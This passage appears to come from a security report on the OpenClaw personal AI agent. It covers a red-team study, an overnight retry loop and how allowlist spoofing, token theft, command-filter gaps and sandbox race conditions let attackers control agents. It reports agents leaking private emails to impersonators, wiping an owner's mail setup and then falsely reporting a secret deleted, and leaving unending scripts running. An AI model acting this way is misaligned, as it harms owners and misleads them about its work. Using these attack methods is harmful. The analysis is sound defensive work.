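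An ordinary action can also do harm when an agent repeats it. MEXC's *OpenClaw AI agent goes rogue, spamming users after iMessage access granted*, a repost of a news story, reports that after Chris Boyd gave his agent access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and people on their contact list before he shut it down. The story does not establish the cause.

The retry loop is the best-understood form of repetition. Suppose an agent has to upload a report to a website, but the password has expired. The site rejects the upload, and the harness adds the error message to the context window. The task is unfinished, so the model requests the same upload again and gets the same error. A conventional program usually stops after a fixed number of attempts. In an agent, the model determines whether to try again, and it has no information about the elapsed time or the bill unless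 the harness supplies it. Without a limit in the harness, the loop continues until the upload works, the model tries something else, the credit runs out or the user stops it.

One user woke up to such a loop. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, quote a Reddit post according to which an agent burned about 2 million tokens in six hours overnight. The post is the only evidence for the figure, but the arithmetic is plausible, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at every attempt. If the conversation starts at *c* tokens and each failure adds *g* more, then *n* attempts use

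*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

If the first attempt uses 10,000 tokens and each failure adds 500 to every later attempt, 72 attempts use just under 2 million tokens. An agent would reach that total in six hours at the modest rate of one attempt every five minutes. The tokens added by failures grow with the square of the number of attempts, so 144 attempts would use about 6.6 million tokens, more than three times as many.

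The cost of a loop is the number of input tokens times their price, plus the number of output tokens times theirs. Prices differ between models and change often, so the figures here use assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Nearly all the tokens in a retry loop are input. If 95% of the 2 million tokens were input, the night cost 1.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $25 = $12. A week at the same rate would use 56 million tokens and cost $336.

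Twelve dollars is a small sum, and it matters mainly because nothing would have stopped it from growing. A fixed nightly budget would have capped it, but would also cut off a long job that was going well. Stopping after five identical errors is more precise, but it misses a loop in which each attempt differs slightly, so a harness should probably have both. Willison titled an October 2026 post "We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything".

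### Six agents and twenty researchers

The cases so far come from users and victims who pieced events together afterwards. Shapira and colleagues instead set up agents to watch them fail. They ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had access to the chat service Discord, email, permanent storage and an unrestricted command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

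Several of the worst failures needed only conversation:

- A researcher with no authority over an agent claimed to be short of time and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
- Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but handed over the whole email, number included, when the request was for the message itself.
- An agent that had promised to keep a stranger's secret had no tool for deleting the email containing it. With the stranger's approval, it wiped its owner's local mail setup instead, and then reported the secret deleted. The email was still on the mail provider's server.
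- A researcher posing as the owner invented an emergency about a named man, and the agent sent the accusation to its whole mailing list.

The impersonation required only a changed display name. In the original channel, the agent noticed the different account number and refused, but in a new private channel it accepted the name.

The researchers also tried to provoke loops. In the first attempt, the agent checked some files, saw no more changes and stopped. Later, an agent responded to a monitoring request by starting two background scripts with no end condition and reporting that the setup was complete. Two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Their hourly token use was 1/1,200 of the overnight retry loop's, and at the prices assumed above, the exchange would cost well under two dollars. A long-running loop can therefore be cheap,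 but the scripts with no end condition stayed on the owner's server.

These results show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. The participants were trying to cause trouble, and the study also records attacks that the agents resisted, including more than 14 variations on fake signs of authority. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents mostly asked their owners for detailed directions. Faulty scheduling may explain part of this, but the pattern persisted after an update. MJ Rathbun's 59-hour stretch was therefore probably due in large part to its operator's order to schedule reminders for almost everything.

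### Wrong goal, vague request or missing limits

Shambaugh calls the matplotlib case misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agent pursued something its makers and users would not endorse. A wrong goal doesn't explain the gym case well, because the agent was pursuing what Andrew wanted, a better place in the queue, though by a method he would have rejected. It explains the matplotlib case better, since nobody has admitted to wanting an attack, but the personality file had encouraged a fight.

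A vague request explains Luo's dating profile fairly well, since he could have named the platforms he had in mind. Andrew is harder to blame, because few people would think to add "and do not cancel anyone else's booking" to a question about a waiting list, and users cannot list every unacceptable method in advance.

Each of these harms can be explained by a missing limit. The gym's server should have refused the cancellation, the operator could have required approval before publication, and a budget would have ended the retry loop. But almost any harm can be explained afterwards by the absence of something that would have prevented it. The model's choices mattered too. In Aikido's experiment, the same check was missing in all ten runs, but the agent cancelled someone's booking in only two. Limits should still come first because, as with Yue's mailbox, they hold whatever the model does.

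A full record could settle many of the open questions. It would contain the exact text the model received at each step, every tool call and its result, every message and approval from the user, and the history of the standing files, all timestamped. In the MJ Rathbun case, it would show whether the operator sent an order before the attack and who wrote "Don't stand down". In Luo's case, it would show where the agent first encountered MoltMatch. In Andrew's case, the gym's server log could independently confirm the cancellation.

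The harness and the outside services have to produce this record, since an agent's own report can be false, as it was about the secret that was still on the mail server. The record also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Model providers hold part of it, but MJ Rathbun's operator had switched between several providers, so no single company had the whole record.

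## Flaws in the program that connects the model to the computer

A model that never misjudged a request could still follow a stranger's instructions, because the harness determines whose messages reach the model and what happens to its tool calls. Most flaws in the harness are of types that security engineers knew long before language models. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the OpenClaw advisories by the part of the harness they affect, then compared the code before and after selected repairs. The comparison shows what the developers had assumed in each piece of code that was repaired.

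### A name that anyone could adopt

Each OpenClaw adapter checks senders against an allowlist of the people who may give the agent orders. Messaging services usually identify a person by both a permanent ID that the service assigns and a readable name that the account holder can usually change.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations run on their own servers, sends the sender's permanent ID and display name with every message. OpenClaw's adapter first compared the ID with the operator's allowlist and, if that failed, compared the display name. Suppose an operator put "alice" on the allowlist, meaning the account whose permanent ID is alice. Ben, who has an account on the same server, could change his display name to "alice" and send the agent an order without Alice's password or any special rights.

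GitHub's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) rates this flaw 9.3, or critical. It affected only people who had installed the optional Nextcloud Talk plugin. The code listed "name" as one of the ways a sender could match, and Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the developers knowingly accepted names for convenience, without considering that Ben could choose his own name.

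Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets its holder register a unique username. An approved user can give up that username or transfer it, and the next holder would have inherited the user's access to the agent. The operator might never learn of the change. GitHub's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) rates this flaw 6.9 on the same version of the CVSS scale. The score is lower because the advisory lists a smaller effect on the secrecy and integrity of data, not because it lists a more difficult attack.

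Both repairs mainly removed code. The Nextcloud Talk function no longer receives the display name, so it cannot compare that name with anything. Adding a check instead would have left the unsafe comparison in the code, where another check could miss it. The developers did not have to build anything new, because every message already contained the permanent ID.

Removing the feature would have broken the allowlists of operators who had listed Telegram usernames, so the developers added a warning and a repair command. The command looks up the number behind each username on Telegram and writes it into the settings. Because this lookup still relies on the username, it would presumably record the new holder's number if the username had already passed to someone else.

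### Why the same mistake came back

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute thirteen advisories to this one mistake, in adapters for services including Google Chat, Matrix and iMessage. Programmers wrote each adapter separately, following the conventions of its service, and the adapters shared no function for identifying a sender. The programmers therefore had to decide for each adapter which field to trust, and many chose the readable one. The researchers argue that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all thirteen.

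The developers handled Discord more cautiously than Telegram. OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, so two different names could become identical. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026), the fix preferred account IDs and added a warning, but names "remain supported for compatibility". OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in (#24907)* turned off direct name matching by default but kept it as an emergency option. In March, GitHub's *OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default* (2026) described the same mistake with group names on Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service.

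VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* describes flaws in how the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams handled names at startup. When an adapter started, it looked up each name on the allowlist and stored the ID of the account that had that name. While running, it could then compare permanent IDs. If Ben changed his name to "alice" shortly before a restart, the adapter could store his ID instead of Alice's. The later ID check would work correctly but admit Ben, even if he had changed his name back.

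IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) credits the discovery to security engineer Philip Garabandic, whose AI-driven tool looked for patterns from earlier OpenClaw flaws. GitHub's advisory on the Slack flaw, *OpenClaw* (2026), rates its severity at 8.6 and lists 2026.5.3 as the first stable version with the fix. Version 2026.5.7 fixed the Discord flaw, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, and the Matrix flaw, according to GitLab. The Telegram fix had already come out in February, in version 2026.2.14.

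Telegram and Nextcloud Talk, whose adapters had stopped accepting names, are not among the five. This is good evidence for removing the feature instead of keeping it with a warning. Accepting names made settings files easier to read, since people recognise "@alice" more easily than a nine-digit number, but it was also a reason to keep translating names into IDs in the adapters.

A correct check also gives no protection when a message bypasses it. OffSeq's *OpenClaw* describes a Telegram flaw in which the harness could mark a person as authorised when they used an interactive control in a chat, before checking them against the allowlist. Version 2026.5.6 fixed the flaw.

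Even a permanent ID is useful only if the message really comes from the service. Some services deliver messages by calling a webhook, a web address on the operator's side, and sign each delivery so that the recipient can verify its origin. Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories about missing or faulty verification. For the telephone service Twilio, operators could skip the check in certain network arrangements, an option the documentation described as "less secure". Without the check, anyone who could reach the webhook could have forged a message with a permitted sender's ID.

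In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a model mistook someone for its owner because of a changed display name. The adapter flaws let someone use the same deception on the code that was supposed to keep him from reaching the model.

### How one web page could take over a local agent

The operator manages OpenClaw through a web page called the control page. This page stores an access token, a secret string that proves to the gateway that a connection comes from the operator. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by the security company depthfirst, explains how an attacker could obtain this token. depthfirst found the flaw with its automated code analysis, and one of its researchers worked out how to combine it with another flaw.

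The theft relied on three things that the control page did:

1. It accepted a gateway address from the link that opened the page, and saved it.
2. It connected to that address as soon as it loaded.
3. It sent the access token as part of the connection.

Each step has a sensible purpose. An operator may want to connect to a gateway on another computer, an automatic connection saves time, and a gateway needs the token to recognise its operator. But the page never checked whose address it had received, so an attacker could put his own server's address into a link and the page would send him the token. A hostile website could open the link automatically, so the victim only had to visit the site.

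By default, the gateway accepts only local connections, so an attacker needs more than the token to reach it. The depthfirst researcher got past this restriction with a second flaw. A browser rule called the same-origin policy limits what a page from one site can do with another site, but it does not protect WebSocket connections, a type of continuous connection that OpenClaw's gateway uses. The server has to check which site opened the connection, and OpenClaw's gateway did not.

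The hostile page was running in a browser on the victim's computer, so it could connect to the local gateway and present the stolen token. The gateway accepted the connection because it came from the victim's computer with a valid token. GitHub's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), the official advisory, also describes the victim's browser as the bridge to the gateway, and adds that the flaw affected any installation whose user had logged in to the control page.

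The token also let the attacker change the agent's safety settings. In the demonstration, the researcher turned off the prompts for dangerous commands and made the commands run on the computer itself instead of in the sandbox. He did not need a flaw in the sandbox, because an operator is allowed to switch it off. According to depthfirst, the takeover was complete within milliseconds of the visit, and the victim did not have to type or approve anything.

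This result follows from OpenClaw's trust model, which treats an authenticated operator as fully trusted. That is convenient for a single user, but the gateway cannot distinguish the user from a thief with the same token. Requiring a second proof of identity to disable the sandbox would have limited the damage. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a similar check for remote changes to the rules on which commands may run.

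INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the record of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8. Under the public formula, it would score 9.8 if the victim did not have to open a page. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes a 3 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which classed the technical impact as total and the state of exploitation as a proof of concept, meaning that a working demonstration existed, not that CISA knew of attacks on users.

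Other people could find the flaw without much effort. Ethiack's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* reports that the company's automated tester found a takeover of this kind in about an hour and 40 minutes, without access to the source code.

Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by making the control page require the user's confirmation before connecting to a new gateway. The security company SonicWall says this deters the simple one-click attack. The protection still depends on the user refusing an unfamiliar address, although a request to change gateways should look suspicious to someone reading an unrelated website. Updating also does not cancel a leaked token, so depthfirst told users to replace theirs if they suspected a theft.

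Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in a tool that the model uses to contact OpenClaw's gateway. Like the control page, the tool accepted an address from outside without checking it. A tool call could specify any address, and the harness would send the token there. The fix permits only local addresses and one that the operator has configured. The paper gives this flaw the same advisory number as the control-page flaw, but GitHub describes only the control page under that number.

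### Why the text of a command is a poor guide

When an operator limits the agent to a list of permitted commands, the harness compares the text of each command with that list and passes the permitted ones to the shell, the program that interprets and runs them. This filter is reliable only if it always interprets the text exactly as the shell does.

The Codex user who lost a whole disk in February lost it because two Windows command interpreters happened to parse a command differently. An attacker can deliberately search for text that a filter and the shell parse differently.

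OpenClaw's developers repaired three such flaws between 22 and 24 February. In each, the filter interpreted a command differently from the shell. One flaw involved how the text was divided, another which program would run, and the third which of a program's options applied. The developers treated these as separate bugs, but Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the text of a command is enough to establish what it will do.

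The flaw concerning programs also affected permanent permissions. A user can tell OpenClaw to always allow a command, but some programs can do the work of many others. If the user approved one harmless use of such a program, the harness could record permission for the whole program. It would then run later commands through that program without asking the user, including ones the user would have refused. The developers had to write a new component to handle these programs because the old code did not account for them.

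A longer list of forbidden patterns offers limited protection, because shell languages have many ways to write the same action and an attacker needs only one that the filter's author missed. The paper recommends rejecting any command that the filter cannot interpret with certainty. This would also block some legitimate commands, and an operator who is tired of refusals may turn the filter off.

The paper also suggests bypassing the shell. The harness would give the operating system a program's name and arguments as separate items, leaving no text for a second interpreter to read differently. The agent would lose the shell's convenient ways of combining commands, and the operator would still have to decide whether the program itself is safe, since a permitted program may be able to start others or run a script.

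These flaws made no difference on installations that let the agent run anything without asking, because there was no filter to get around. They mattered to operators who had restricted their agents and had probably given them more access because of those restrictions.

### What a sandbox depends on

A sandbox limits which files and connections a command can reach, without having to analyze what the command does. This is a sounder approach, but someone has to set the limits correctly, and the software has to enforce them when the command tries to reach a file or connection.

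OpenClaw can run tools in a container managed by Docker, a program for isolating software. The container's settings specify which of the computer's folders it may use. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had passed these settings to Docker without checking them, on the assumption that only the operator would write them. A malicious plugin, or an agent with access to the settings, could have requested a connection to Docker's own controls and used it to escape the container.

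The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. It includes a new component that refuses access to a list of sensitive locations. According to the paper, the isolation had previously come from Docker's default settings, not from anything OpenClaw enforced. The developers had fixed the display-name flaw by removing code, but here there was no faulty check to remove. Like any such list, the new one does not cover locations that nobody thought to include.

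Even with correct settings, the harness can write to the wrong file if a process swaps the file after the harness checks its location. For example, a process in the sandbox might ask the harness to write to notes.txt. The harness checks that notes.txt is inside the permitted folder, then opens the file and writes to it. If the process replaces notes.txt with a link to a file outside the folder after the check but before the harness opens it, the harness writes to that other file.

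Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It resembles the September accident with the Windows junctions, except that an attacker creates the link after the check, whereas the junctions already existed.

The gap may last only a fraction of a millisecond, but a program can try again and again. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. Shortening the gap therefore only delays an attacker who keeps trying. Opening the file first and then checking the open file works better, because pointing the name at a different file afterwards does not change which file is open.

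### The four flaws of Claw Chain

*Claw Chain* (2026), by the data-security company Cyera, describes two flaws of this type. Cyera reported four flaws to OpenClaw's developers in April and published its account on 15 May, after the repairs of 23 April.

| Flaw | Score given by Cyera | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | 9.6 | Writing to files outside the sandbox |
| CVE-2026-44115 | 8.8 | Reading keys and passwords through a command that had passed the filter |
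| CVE-2026-44118 | 7.8 | Claiming the owner's rights |
| CVE-2026-44113 | 7.7 | Reading files outside the sandbox |

The reading and writing flaws were in OpenShell, one of the sandboxes that OpenClaw can use. Both depended on the delay between checking a file's location and using the file.

The flaw that disclosed keys also arose because the command filter and the shell interpreted the same command differently. Programs often receive keys and passwords as environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to other programs it starts. A command can refer to one by name. The filter approved the command when it contained only the name, and the shell then replaced the name with the secret value.

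In CVE-2026-44118, the harness accepted a program's claim that it was acting for the owner without checking the claim against the program's login session. This resembles the display-name mistake, because in both cases the person or program being checked supplied the evidence. The program still needed a valid token and had to be running on the same computer.

To exploit any of the four flaws, an attacker first needs a foothold, which in Cyera's scenario means code running inside the sandbox. A malicious plugin or a prompt injection might provide it. This requirement makes an attack harder, but it is only partly reassuring, since people use a sandbox because they expect that some code inside it may be hostile.

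From the foothold, an attacker could read credentials and private files and gain the owner's control over the gateway and its scheduled tasks. He could then use the flaw that allowed writing to change the agent's settings or leave a back door to keep his access. Cyera says this would be hard to detect with conventional monitoring, because each step looks like normal agent behaviour. The company sells products for detecting such activity, but its argument is convincing, since personal agents read files and change schedules as part of their work. Its disclosure does not report an attack on a real user.

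The severity of the two file flaws is also uncertain. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists two scores for each, 9.6 and 6.3 for the write flaw and 7.7 and 6.3 for the read flaw. The lower score would put both flaws in the medium range.

### How moderate flaws combine into full control

A CVSS score describes one flaw at a time. It is lower if an attacker first needs something else, such as an account or a foothold on the machine. In a chain of flaws, an earlier flaw supplies what the next one requires, so the condition that lowered the later flaw's score no longer offers much protection.

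Suwansathit and colleagues describe such a chain in OpenClaw's gateway. The first flaw is in the tool that could send the access token to an outside address. On its own, this flaw exposes the token but leaves the rules about permitted commands in place. A second flaw allowed an authenticated operator to rewrite those rules through the same route that the harness used for running commands. That seems tolerable on its own because the project trusts operators, but a thief with the token counts as one. He could add his own program to the permitted list and then run it with full access to the computer.

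Each part of the harness relied on another part to do the checking. The gateway code assumed that only trustworthy callers would supply an address. The tool code assumed that the address would be safe, though nothing enforced this. The code for running commands assumed that anyone allowed to run a command should also be allowed to change the rules for commands. According to the paper, each assumption was reasonable as long as nobody was attacking the system.

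The paper describes the whole path as unauthenticated, meaning that the attacker starts without a password or token. But the attacker still needs the model to make the first tool call, and would have to manipulate it into doing so, perhaps through text that it reads.

The paper also says that chains across layers are hard to stop by repairing individual layers. This is too pessimistic about any particular chain, because a chain that needs all of its flaws fails when developers repair any one of them. OpenClaw's developers repaired every flaw in this chain. The claim applies better to future chains, because an operator's token still carries extensive rights by design under the trust model. Anyone who finds a new way to steal one could probably do much the same damage as before.

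### Are scattered trust decisions the root cause?

Suwansathit and colleagues identify a dominant pattern behind the advisories. OpenClaw decides what to trust separately in each layer, and often at each point in the code where the question comes up, instead of applying a common policy in one place. They would replace this with a single check on every request. The request would carry a record of where it came from, and the check would consider whether that source may run the requested command in the requested way.

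In OpenClaw, one agent session can send a message to another. The harness used to store such messages as though the user had typed them, but it now labels them as coming from another session. The paper proposes similar labels for every piece of text that enters the context window.

The identity flaws support their diagnosis well, because the same error appeared in one adapter after another and was still turning up months after the first repairs. VPNCentral also blames the separate adapters and recommends a shared library for authorisation. The Telegram control that took effect before the allowlist fits this pattern too, since one route to the agent applied the rule later than the others.

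Scattered decisions are a weaker explanation for the failure of the command filter. OpenClaw had a central mechanism for judging commands, which failed because it relied on a mistaken idea of what the text of a command can reveal. A better explanation is what the paper calls a closed-world assumption, the belief that inputs come from a known and cooperative set of sources. The timing flaws in the sandbox could also occur without scattered decisions, because even a single, central check becomes unreliable if the file can change afterward.

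A shared identity function might have had the same flaw as the separate ones. The developers of the Nextcloud Talk adapter deliberately accepted display names. If they had written the shared function with the same aim, every channel could have been open to impersonation at once. Sharing would still have helped, because reviewers would have had only one function to examine and one repair would have covered every adapter. The claim that it would have prevented all thirteen flaws depends on the auditor noticing the problem.

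The paper also has no comparison group. It examines only OpenClaw, so it cannot show how many flaws the project would have had with a central policy and the same pace of development. Supporting fifteen messaging services and releasing a new version every two days would strain almost any design. Scattered decisions seem to explain well why mistakes recurred and combined, but only partly why the developers made them.

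### Similar weaknesses in two proprietary systems

These problems can also occur at a company with formal security reviews. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two proprietary agent products that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. Neither product was a personal agent, so the useful comparison is between their design and that of personal agents.

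The first was an assistant that analyses reported bugs in software projects and proposes repairs. It had a list of permitted commands, a list of forbidden options and a ban on some shell features. The testers still ran commands of their own, because some permitted programs had little-known functions for starting other programs. The assistant also skipped its check for forbidden commands once a command had matched the permitted list, so one check relied on another being sufficient, as in OpenClaw's gateway.

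The container around this assistant provided little isolation. From inside it, the testers could reach cloud storage with copies of other customers' projects. The assistant's developers had assumed that the company's existing infrastructure was secure because it had already hosted ordinary applications. OpenClaw similarly relied on Docker's defaults. But unlike an ordinary application, which runs code that its programmers wrote in advance, an agent can produce new code in response to a stranger's bug report.

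The developers had also relied on human approval, arguing that a user who asked the assistant to examine a bug report had consented to everything it then did. The testers showed that a report could contain instructions that were invisible on the normal page but present in the text the assistant received, so the user would have approved the request without seeing them.

The second product let customers build their own agents and ran their Python code with few restrictions. Its containers could connect freely to the outside world. They also kept data between sessions, so one customer might have found files left by another. The operators had intended to run customers' code, so the main fault was in how that code was isolated, and a better command filter would not have helped.

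Eykholt and colleagues conclude that many agent vulnerabilities repeat weaknesses long known from other computer systems. Two products are too few to establish how common the weaknesses are, and the testers had access to the first product's code, which sped up their work. The tests show that command filters and poorly isolated containers can fail in the same ways under stricter development practices. They provide no evidence about display names, because neither product took orders through messaging adapters like OpenClaw's.

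## Installations open to the internet and passwords in plain files

If an owner puts the gateway on the internet without a login, an attacker can get in without finding a flaw in the harness. In the last week of January 2026, scanners found OpenClaw's gateway at thousands of public addresses. Copies that answer connections from the public internet are called exposed instances. Some also stored the keys to their owners' other accounts in readable files.

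### How a private program becomes public

A program that accepts connections listens on one or more of the computer's network addresses. The address 127.0.0.1, called loopback, exists only inside the computer, so only programs running there can connect to it. A program set to 0.0.0.0 listens on every address the computer has. At home, a router usually blocks outside connections even with that setting. A rented cloud server often has a public address, so the same setting can open the program to anyone on the internet.

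An owner may have a sensible reason to change the address. If the agent runs on a rented server so that it can work overnight, the owner cannot open the control page directly from a laptop while the gateway listens only on loopback. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that the project recommended an SSH tunnel for this, an encrypted connection through which the laptop's requests arrive as local ones. Changing the address is easier than setting up a tunnel because it requires editing only one word in the settings.

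OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that Docker handles traffic to a container's published ports with its own forwarding rules. An owner who blocks one of these ports in the server's ordinary firewall can therefore leave it open without noticing.

A reverse proxy is a program that takes requests from the internet and passes them to another program, often on the same machine. It can expose a gateway even if the gateway listens only on loopback, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Suppose Ben sends a request to Anna's server. The proxy accepts it and opens its own connection to the gateway at 127.0.0.1, so the request appears to come from Anna's server. If the gateway accepts local connections without a login, it will accept Ben's request too.

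Proxies usually attach the sender's real address to a request, but the sender can also attach a false one. The gateway must therefore accept addresses only from trusted proxies, and those proxies must overwrite any address the sender supplied. GitLab describes a flaw in OpenClaw's adapter for BlueBubbles, a bridge to iMessage. The adapter skipped these precautions and treated every request from loopback as authenticated, so strangers whose requests came through a local proxy could bypass its password and insert forged messages. Version 2026.2.12 fixed the flaw. The gateway now rejects requests from a local proxy that the operator has not listed.

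### Did early versions listen on every address?

Published accounts disagree about how far OpenClaw caused the exposure. Delante's *Moltbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) attributes it to a default configuration that often listened on all addresses. The project's own records contradict this for ordinary computers. Clawdis' *docs(changelog): add 2.0.0-beta1 entry* (2025) records the gateway's first default, in an early test version rather than the version 2.0 of August 2026. OpenClaw's *Changelog* covers January, and an advisory listed by GitLab confirms the default for February.

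| Version | Listening address and login |
|---|---|
| 2.0.0-beta1 (14 December 2025) | Gateway on loopback only; an optional bridge for paired devices listens on all addresses |
| 2026.1.10 | Setup chooses a token login by default, even on loopback |
| 2026.1.21 | The automatic setting tries loopback first |
| 2026.1.24-3 | Stricter treatment of connections through a proxy |
| 2026.1.29 | Operators can no longer turn the login off |
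| Up to 2026.2.9 | Loopback by default |
| Current documentation | Loopback on ordinary computers, all addresses inside a container; login required |

Delante's claim is therefore wrong for a standard installation, though the rule for containers makes it partly true today. That rule is probably newer than the January exposure, since the automatic setting still preferred loopback then. An optional part of the harness, a helper for the Chrome extension, was also an exception. It could listen on all addresses if its settings contained a wildcard address, according to *CVE-2026-28395* in NVD, the US vulnerability database. Writers may also have mistaken the settings of exposed copies for the default, because a scan finds only the copies that are open.

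The gateway's login rules changed more than its address did. Until version 2026.1.29, an owner could run the gateway without authentication. The next release fixed a bug that could turn a missing token into the easily guessed word "undefined". Current versions will not start if the token is that word, blank, or an example copied from the documentation.

A login also has to be hard to guess. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* describes a flaw that let a website the user visited connect to a gateway on loopback and try passwords until one worked. At an assumed 100 guesses a second, trying 100,000 common passwords would take less than 17 minutes. Version 2026.2.25 fixed the flaw. OpenClaw now suggests a random token with 2^256 possible values, and its built-in audit warns about any token or password shorter than 24 characters.

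### What a scan can recognise

An internet scanner contacts one address after another, tries the ports where services usually answer and stores the replies. OpenClaw's default port is 18789. An open port alone is weak evidence of an OpenClaw installation, so Censys searched the stored replies for control pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control".

That search would miss any copy whose page already used the name OpenClaw, which the project had adopted the day before the count. It would also miss copies whose owners used Cloudflare Tunnel, a relay service that lets them keep the server's own port closed. But it would count a decoy whose page had the title being searched for.

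A matching title shows only that a control page is reachable. It does not show whether a stranger can get past that page, and Censys found that most copies still required a token. The title contains no version number, so it does not show whether the owner has installed the latest fixes. It also does not show whether anyone uses the copy. Someone may have tried the agent for an afternoon, connected no accounts and forgotten to switch the server off. A scanner could learn more by trying to log in or run a command, but doing so without the owner's permission would be a break-in.

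### From 954 instances to 250,000

The first counts of exposed OpenClaw copies were small. An X user called fmdz found 954 with a simple scan, many of them without any authentication, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported a much larger number for the security company Bitsight, and BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* reported an even larger one. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) revisited Censys's count at the end of March. The highest figure, reported in AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, comes from a public list of exposed copies.

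| Date in 2026 | Instances | Scanner and method |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | 954 | fmdz: open gateway ports |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys: page titles, up from about 1,000 in under a week |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Bitsight: all copies observed in 13 days |
| February | Over 40,000 | Researchers cited by BeyondMachines: copies reachable from the internet |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys: copies that answered a probe that day |
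| May | 65,000 and 180,000 | Shodan and ZoomEye, search engines for connected devices |
| No date given | 250,586 | Watchboard: listed copies with their activity status |

These figures cannot be read as a single trend. CyberDesserts reports that exposure had fallen sharply since February, yet the March count is higher than every February count in the table. Both can be true if the March method detected copies that the earlier methods missed. The length of the observation also affects the count, because over 13 days a server that changes its address can appear twice, and a copy that ran for one day counts as much as one that ran throughout.

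A total of 245,000 from May was the sum of the Shodan and ZoomEye figures. Addition gives the right answer only if no copy appears in both lists. For two lists *A* and *B*, the number of different entries is

|*A* ∪ *B*| = |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|.

Anywhere from none to all of Shodan's 65,000 entries could also be in ZoomEye's list, so the two lists together contained between 180,000 and 245,000 different instances. A large overlap is far more likely than none because both services scan the same internet. The lower figure is a firm minimum only if every ZoomEye entry was a genuine instance that still responded.

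Comparing the lists would have been more useful than adding them. If 50,000 copies had appeared in both, for example, the lists would have held 195,000 different copies. The overlap would also have helped estimate how many copies neither scanner found, in the same way that ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimated total would be 65,000 × 180,000 / 50,000 = 234,000, which leaves 39,000 copies missed by both scanners. This method assumes that the scanners find copies independently. In practice, a copy that is easy to find with one is probably easy to find with the other, which makes the estimate too low.

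The watchboard lists 250,586 copies, about four times the number that Censys had confirmed as live in March. The list records whether each copy is active, so it presumably includes some inactive ones. None of these counts gives the share of users who exposed their agents, because nobody has published a reliable number of installations.

### Exposed and exploitable

BeyondMachines reported that about 15,200 of the 40,000 exposed copies (38%) were vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run commands on them. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates firms' security, blamed both badly configured access controls and known flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

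The other 24,800 copies were not necessarily safe, because an attacker doesn't need a flaw to get into a copy with no login or a weak password. Missing logins seem to have been the smaller problem by the end of January. Even if all 954 copies in the first scan had lacked a login, they would have been only 4% of the copies that Censys counted.

The 15,200 were not all easy targets either, because CVE-2026-25253, the control-page flaw, worked only if the user opened a hostile page. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) looked for that flaw among control pages open to the internet. Such a search finds owners who need to update but misses vulnerable copies that listen only on loopback.

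Records published by SANS Internet Storm Center show that somebody was looking for such installations. They come from a honeypot, a decoy computer that logs what visitors try to reach. Between 10 March and 13 April 2026 it recorded 52 requests connected with AI tools, or about three every two days. The search terms included OpenClaw and Clawdbot but also Claude, OpenAI and Hugging Face, so only some of the requests may have concerned OpenClaw. The records cannot show how often attackers succeed on real machines.

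### Why one stolen file can open many accounts

An agent that works while its user sleeps has to get into the user's accounts without asking for a password. The simplest way is to store the keys in a text file that the harness reads when it starts. A community tutorial by Datawhale recommends keeping the keys to AI models in such a file, in OpenClaw's folder. BeyondMachines reports that in January researchers found secrets in exposed Clawdbot instances, including model keys in plain text, tokens for chat bots and credentials for other online accounts.

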